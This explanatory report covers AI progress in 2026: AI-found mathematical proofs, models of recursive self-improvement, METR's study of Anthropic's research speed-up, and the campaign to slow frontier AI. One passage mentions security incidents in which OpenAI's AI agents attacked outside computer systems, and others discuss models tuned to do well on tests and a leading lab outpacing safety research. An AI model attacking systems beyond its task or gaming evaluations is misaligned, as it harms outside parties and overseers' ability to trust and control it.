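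The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of problems across all the tiers. If Tier 4 had the same error rate, a perfect model might have scored only 58 per cent on the original. But a score of 5 per cent is far below that, so most of the rise must be real.

In 2026 AI also began to settle questions that no human had settled.

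| Announced | Result | Outside checks by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture false in three dimensions | Confirmed, and easy to repeat |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid | The computer-checked proof runs, but differs from the written one |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | Uneven: many have computer-checked proofs, others don't |
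| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | Accepted by five physicists whom OpenAI convened |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force | Incomplete, because a data file is missing |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis true | Computer-checked proof certified, though nobody has read all of it |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions, built from polynomials, that move points around in space. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches or folds the space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture said, another polynomial function can always move the points back. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* recounts that several well-known mathematicians claimed proofs, all of which contained subtle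 errors. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked Claude Fable 5 about the problem during the World Cup final and got a function that sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The function's Jacobian determinant is always −2, but the function sends three different points to the same place, as NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) explains. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the function has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

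The other results are much harder to check. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time, at which point the equations break down. OpenAI published a 166-page proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

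The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It's unclear how many of them outside mathematicians have since confirmed.

### How steady progress produces a jump

Suppose a proof has ten steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole proof right with probability p^10. Suppose also that an expert needs two weeks to check each attempt and 26 weeks to prove the result herself.

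| Each step right | Ten-step proof right | 100-step proof right | Checking per correct ten-step proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | practically never | 36 weeks |
| 80% | 11% | practically never | 19 weeks |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 6 weeks |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 2 weeks |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 2 weeks |

A mathematician, like a programmer, saves time by handing a task to AI only if its success rate is high enough, in this example just over 77 per cent per step. At 99 per cent, the model does nearly all the work. For longer proofs, this shift comes later. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right has almost no chance of completing a 100-step proof, so someone who tested it only on long proofs would see no sign of progress until shortly before it succeeded.

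Lean greatly lowers the success rate a model needs to be useful. It can reject failed proofs with little computation, so an expert only needs to look at an attempt that passes. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000 independent tries. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked together, so this calculation doesn't describe what they did, but it helps explain why mathematics changed before fields that lack such a checker. More tries won't help, however, if the model can't find an idea that the proof needs.

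### Telling the two apart from inside

Steadily falling error rates would also produce a jump like this, so the jump doesn't prove that AI progress is explosive. The next table compares two imaginary paths for a model that starts with a 10 per cent error rate on each step. On the steady path, the error rate halves every six months. On the explosive path, the first halving takes nine months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

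| Score on ten-step proofs | Steady path | Explosive path |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | start | start |
| 60% | month 6 | month 9 |
| 78% | month 12 | month 15 |
| 88% | month 18 | month 19 |
| 94% | month 24 | month 22 |
| 98% | month 36 | month 25 |

For a year and a half, the explosive path looks slower. By the time it pulls ahead, the score has only a few points left to gain, and on a test of 43 problems one problem is worth more than two points. Yet on the explosive path, all further halvings would happen before month 27 unless something stopped them. Tests scored from 0 to 100 per cent, including FrontierMath, can show that models have improved a great deal, but they are poor at showing whether the improvement is speeding up.

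Famous open problems have no such ceiling, but nobody knows how hard they are until somebody solves them. A formula short enough for a social media post settled the Jacobian conjecture. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said the result hadn't changed his view of what AI can do, since machines can easily search through huge numbers of polynomials. Experts had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved (the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven in 2000 and offers $1 million for each). In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Tadeusz Balaban, whose work the Yang–Mills proof builds on, would have completed the proof by the 1990s.

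Spending also affects the results. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes proof cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, several times the prize. If a company spends a hundred times as much on one problem as on the last, a more impressive result doesn't necessarily mean that the model has improved.

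Even the people running these systems were surprised. OpenAI tried its new model on all six open Millennium problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (*OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, The Pioneer, 2026). On 12 August, Howlett reported that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). A hundred days later, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

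The claim that people living through AI progress can't tell steady progress from an explosion is therefore too strong. They could eventually tell the two apart with a measure that has no ceiling and is recorded often enough to show whether each doubling takes less time than the last. But mathematics has no such measure, and the difference may become clear only when little time remains.

### Smith's argument that the difference may not matter

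In a November 2026 blog post, Noah Smith asked, "Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?" He doesn't think the current pace counts as one, but he expects it to make AI superhuman in most fields within years. He therefore suggests that the distinction may matter little.

In mathematics, the outcome would be largely the same whether the singularity was gradual or sudden. If an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, a number theorist who had hoped to prove it first has lost her chance, whether or not AI error rates had been halving at regular intervals.

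Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about most other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson there, and calls the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extrapolates from mathematics to AI research. But testing a new drug requires waiting for results in the world, while checking a proof does not, and this difference alone could make some fields advance years later than others.

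Smith also concedes that deliberately slowing AI works only if progress is steady, which undermines his conclusion. Suppose governments decide to act when the score in the last table reaches 78 per cent, and need a year to agree on how. On the steady path they are ready in month 24, after two more halvings of the error rate. On the explosive path they are ready in month 27, by which time the halvings have, in theory, accelerated without limit. A shortage of chips or electricity would probably slow this, but most of the change would already have happened.

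The distinction may matter a great deal for whether anyone can still influence AI, even if it matters little for what AI can eventually do. If Smith is right that progress is steady for now, the slowdown that campaigners demanded in 2026 is still possible. Waiting for clear evidence of an explosion could make a slowdown impossible, but acting without that evidence risks delaying useful technology needlessly.

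### Checking without understanding

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the true count differs from the estimate as little as possible. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

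In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain why they nevertheless have full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker is unlikely to have let a faulty proof pass. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

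Official recognition will take much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so the institute can't award the Riemann prize before late 2028.

Writing proofs in Lean used to be slow human work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to write one for Fermat's Last Theorem, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude finished in 11 days. Buzzard compiled the code himself, but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

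For centuries, mathematicians could only check a proof by following its reasoning, so confirming a theorem also taught them something about why it was true. Lean can confirm a proof without anyone gaining that understanding. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes James Maynard of Oxford as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

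Calegari's hope is reasonable, because human experts have already worked through one AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes a mathematician who called the proof's implications "staggering".

### Problems, jobs and control

Mathematicians have long used famous problems to decide what to work on, because even failed attempts at hard ones tend to produce new methods. According to Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, Alpöge wrote of losing a main source of inspiration, though he also saw the beginning of something greater across science.

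People still choose the problems and sometimes the approach. Alpöge steered Claude towards a simpler version of the Riemann problem that he understood, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Strogatz's remark from the New York Times and describes Alessandro Masullo, who released an incomplete proof on the same day after almost 12 years of work without AI. Masullo had avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without crediting him.

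Smith wrote in July on Noahpinion that he doesn't expect large numbers of mathematicians to lose their jobs. Universities also employ them to teach, and somebody has to explain the new proofs. Young researchers may be more vulnerable, since they usually win their first posts by proving something new. A theorem that a machine could have found in an afternoon may no longer impress a hiring committee.

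The profession had little time to prepare. In June, researchers from 15 universities called for rules on transparency, attribution and peer review. About three months later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Within days, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, complained of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded with an advisory group that has no say over how fast the company pursues new results.

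The strongest models belong to companies that decide which problems to attempt and what to publish. After the five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof, they released a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written version. They said they didn't claim to fully understand it.

### Outside mathematics

Other people's lives have changed very little as a result. In July Smith noted that AI had reached mathematicians before truckers, and that America had slightly more long-distance trucking jobs than ten years earlier. Witten expects the Yang–Mills proof to make little difference to how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. Most mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so its proof confirms many existing results without changing them.

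Navier–Stokes could eventually matter more. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who works on the problem with Alpöge, told NPR that understanding the equations better could improve models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. But engineers would need to know how the breakdown happens and what it implies for ordinary flows. Although 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, mathematicians are still working out those details from it.

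## The automation of AI research

A gradual take-off could turn into a sudden one if AI took over the research that improves AI. Clinical trials, limited building land and old habits in firms slow AI's effects on the world, but they don't stop a laboratory from using its best model to build a better one. Whether this leads to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good imagined depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

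### The feedback model

Researchers can improve AI without buying new chips by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. The efficiency of AI software therefore doubled roughly every nine months.

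Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling gives the laboratory twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The first doubling in the table takes 12 months.

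| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 16 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| Time until efficiency is 32 times higher | 31 years | 5 years | 34 months |
| Time until it is about 1,000 times higher | 1,023 years | 10 years | 40 months |
| Time for an endless series of doublings | never finishes | never finishes | 41 months |

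At r = 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows over time. At r = 2, growth looks gradual for the first year or two, but efficiency rises 32-fold in the six months before month 40. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months, which corresponds to an r of about 4.5.

Ideas get harder to find on all these paths. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41 per cent more effort than the last, but the workforce has grown by 100 per cent. This weakens the common objection, made in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), that nearly all research meets diminishing returns. The paper gives the example of computer chips, whose capacity kept doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014 while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Research effort therefore had to rise about eighteenfold,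 or a little over four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times. If cumulative effort grew at the same rate, r was about 5. Chips didn't cause an explosion, because better chips did not do the research themselves.

Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he warns against assuming that fast growth will last. In 1960, a well-known model of world population fitted the past well and implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead. Hardly anyone who models an intelligence explosion expects AI to become infinitely capable. Modelers think this kind of formula might fit well for a while, and the practical question is how capable AI becomes before something stops its growth.

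### Chips, experiments and time

The model assumes that a laboratory with twice as many AI researchers makes progress twice as fast. But the researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce raised the pace by only 41 per cent, the faster pace would only offset the extra effort that each successive doubling needs at r = 2. Every doubling would then take 12 months, and there would be no explosion.

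Researchers also need to test their ideas, and laboratories already devote much of their computing power to experiments. A thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would each get a thousandth as much computing time. More efficient software would let some experiments use less computing power, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues add that good training data could run short, or that AI could lack the judgement to choose promising ideas, in which case the speed of research would still depend on people.

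Each round of improvement also takes time, because a new model has to be designed, trained, tested and put to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and proves that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. At r = 2, the ninth doubling would take just over three weeks. If each round takes at least three months, growth can't keep to that schedule after the fifth doubling.

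A fixed generation time rules out a mathematical singularity, but it still allows what most people would call a sudden take-off, because each round could bring a bigger improvement than the last. Ord describes growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite, such as a quantity that goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million in equal steps. If each step took three months, the whole rise would take nine months.

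### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much work AI can do by itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and a system's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's January 2026 update, "Time Horizon 1.1", estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which was released 29 months after GPT-4. The same update put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* gives a more conservative estimate of four months per doubling.

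An intelligence explosion would shorten doubling times like this, but so would other things, such as rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers had recently begun to spend heavily on it, but they could increase this spending very quickly only while it was a small part of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, therefore predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027.

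METR can no longer tell whether this slowdown has happened. To measure a model's time horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and the best models now complete most of its tasks. It measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month earlier, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) had suggested that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR needs to know how long they take skilled people. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours in little more than a year, so new tasks could quickly become too short as well.

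### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote much of that code. The company adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes that if a line of code is worth as much as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that AI has more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree. Kwa's assumption about the value of code is the weak point, because Demirer and colleagues found that a similar jump in lines of code on GitHub brought only 20 per cent more releases.

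In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure how much faster the research is going, since Claude might be leading the easiest quarter of the work.

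OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Asking staff about their productivity is easy but unreliable. In a METR survey (2026), people who used AI tools typically thought the tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and tripled their speed. Yet in early 2025, AI tools slowed down experienced developers who thought they were working faster, according to METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Newer models were probably speeding developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), but METR could no longer rely on its randomised trials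 to measure by how much. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about risk from a small and badly framed staff survey.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

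METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR settled on a factor of about 2 but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The tests consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

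Unreleased models greatly affect estimates of the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress interrupted by a single jump when Mythos appeared. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Outsiders who track only public releases could therefore notice a change of pace several months late.

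METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase would be about 0.7, so AI would have made progress 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff thought AI was helping them far more than that. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to its best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be exaggerating, and they had used the newest model for only a short time. Even if the figure is accurate, overall progress could have sped up much less. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 46 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest,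 the work as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast. People still directed the research and AI mostly assisted them, although METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself.

METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for the speed of take-off, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. His concern is sensible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade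 secrets.

The case for outside access is strong, however, because Anthropic had been less candid in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

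### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A single doubling of the pace of progress isn't an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would double again, and in less time than the first doubling took. If Anthropic keeps making two years' progress every year, it is progressing faster than before but at a constant rate.

Cunningham and colleagues try to find out which is more likely. In their model, algorithms feed back into research in two ways. Past discoveries make the next one easier or, more often, harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery by more than 1 per cent through the two effects combined, with computing power and human staff held fixed.

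The effect through more capable AI is the product of two links, one from algorithms to capability and one from capability to the speed of discovery. Suppose the first effect contributes 0.4, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If the same improvement in algorithms raised capability by 1 per cent instead, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up. A modest change in one link can therefore make growth accelerate, and a bottleneck can make it slow again.

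Using public data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index made that research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has added around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, compared with the 4 times needed. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

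The 9 per cent figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports have often been too high. But the paper came out seven weeks before METR's assessment, so it could not cover Anthropic's newest models. The paper is good evidence that the loop was too weak in the period it covers, but only weak evidence about 2027.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while greater capability lets those researchers do tasks that only people could do before. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It seems absurd that enough computer science freshmen could outdo him. Efficiency alone therefore leaves some tasks that AI can't do at any speed. Capability alone isn't enough either, because it spreads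 the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli finds that capability is probably growing fast enough for an explosion and that efficiency is on the borderline. His estimate of r for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happens in 49 per cent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in all his inputs.

These explosions need not be sudden. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took 12 months, an r of 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, would fit infinitely many doublings into about 22 years, and people would experience most of that period as a gradual take-off. An r of 2.52 would shorten the period to under three years. With an r of 0.45, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the one before.

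### The dispute of autumn 2026

Experts disagreed about the significance of AI's growing role in research well before figures were available. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where some saw this role as a step towards full automation and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Noah Smith's November essay on his blog, Noahpinion, summarises the arguments that followed in 2026. In September the writer Ramez Naam argued there that no explosion was imminent. He said that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last. He also argued that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and he saw no sign that AI was improving faster than before. In a second article, he argued that swarms of agents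 were less effective than many people believed.

METR's assessment has since weakened the last of his main arguments, at least for Anthropic. His point about short tasks was fair in September, but the limit on task length has been rising quickly.

In "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?", the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but show that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

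Ideas are probably getting harder to find, but whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly the effort needed rises. In the feedback model, each doubling takes more effort than the last whatever the value of r. An explosion fails only if the effort needed more than doubles each time, because the AI workforce doubles each time. A company that needed 41 per cent more effort for each successive doubling would be on the explosive path, at r = 2, while one that needed four times as much would be on the fading path, at r = 0.5.

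Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, reasons from progress in mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to a Millennium problem in about three years. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does best, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, and both let a machine check its answers and practise thousands of times. He notes that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and doesn't stop at night or at weekends, so he expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a human one.

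Patel explains well why AI might become an excellent researcher very quickly, but he is less convincing about what would happen next. A computer can check a proof quickly, but often the only sure way to learn whether a training method works on a large model is to train one. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent thinking and programming and 40 spent waiting for experiments. A researcher who thinks and programs 50 times as fast would still need about 41 hours, which makes the whole project only 2.4 times as fast. Patel's case depends on AI finding ways to learn more from each experiment. It may well do so, but his comparison with mathematics doesn't show that it will.

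In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson lists ways to explain Anthropic's faster progress without a feedback loop, including a one-time jump and models that have learned to do well on the tests. METR's evidence that AI did most of the work counts against some of these, but the 80 per cent figure is a guess. Hanson also argues that even real acceleration in mathematics and coding might do little for the rest of the economy. He observes that the number of software engineers and their pay have not noticeably risen, though economists would expect them to rise if AI had made engineers much more productive.

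His second argument would matter less to an AI company. Coding and mathematics are close to the skills that AI research needs, so AI could use them to speed up its own improvement while most other work stayed the same. Capabilities would then take off suddenly inside a few laboratories, and the economic take-off might come years later.

Forecasters have not done well on this question. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. This is possible, but it depends on extending a trend that METR could measure only to within a factor of about two.

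### Warning time and control

On the explosive path at r = 2, a government that waited to see four doublings, each shorter than the last, would be in month 31, and all the remaining doublings would occur within the next ten months. On the steady path, each further doubling would still take a year.

A small lead would also matter much more. If efficiency doubles every 12 months, a company six months ahead of its rival always has software 1.4 times as efficient. On the explosive path, the same lead makes its software 32 times as efficient by month 40. Ord warns that the leader could then take everything, and that research on keeping AI safe might fall behind research on making it more capable. A gradual path leaves several companies with similar systems, so customers can switch between them and none can easily dictate terms to the others.

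Household bills would change less at first, since cheaper AI services do little to lower rent or the cost of care. Jobs outside the laboratories would change quickly only if firms adopted the new systems quickly or the systems could install themselves.

### The measurement that would decide it

The disagreement is largely about r, and the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it. A company could choose a fixed set of tasks, record every few months how much computation its latest methods need to reach a given score, and compare this with all the research effort to date, including work done by AI. If efficiency doubled 1.5 times while cumulative effort doubled once, r would be 1.5. The company would need to allow for growth in its stock of chips, since more chips allow more experiments, which can make researchers look more productive than they are.

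Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24 per cent for all his other inputs together. His simulations never produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, but did so 85 per cent of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

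Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish this rate, along with the shares of research spending that go to people, data and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. A company could publish these figures without revealing how its methods work, though rivals could learn something about where it spends its money. In November, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace within weeks and was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks of publishing what it had withheld.

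## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building AI wanted someone to be able to slow its development. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The campaign that followed gives some idea of how much people can deliberately slow a take-off, and what they would do with the extra time.

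### From the letter to the accord

The signatories complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they weren't asking anyone to change pace yet.

They addressed a government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game who would all prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but who each lose ground if they slow down alone.

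Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to give evaluators access too.

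Governments were less keen. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: safety controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies choose their own auditors, there is no standard test, and none of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

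Meanwhile, the companies had been holding back some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after security incidents in which its AI agents attacked outside computer systems. In late September, Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that two months later OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models. The pause therefore didn't keep new products from customers for long.

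Anthropic announced its own training delay on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also reported that outside evaluators had started work at the company, and outlined a federal law that would require such access. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. So far, though, most American AI regulation has come from the states.

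### How much time the measures buy

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei would like a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

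The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues put these measures into their model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
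| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

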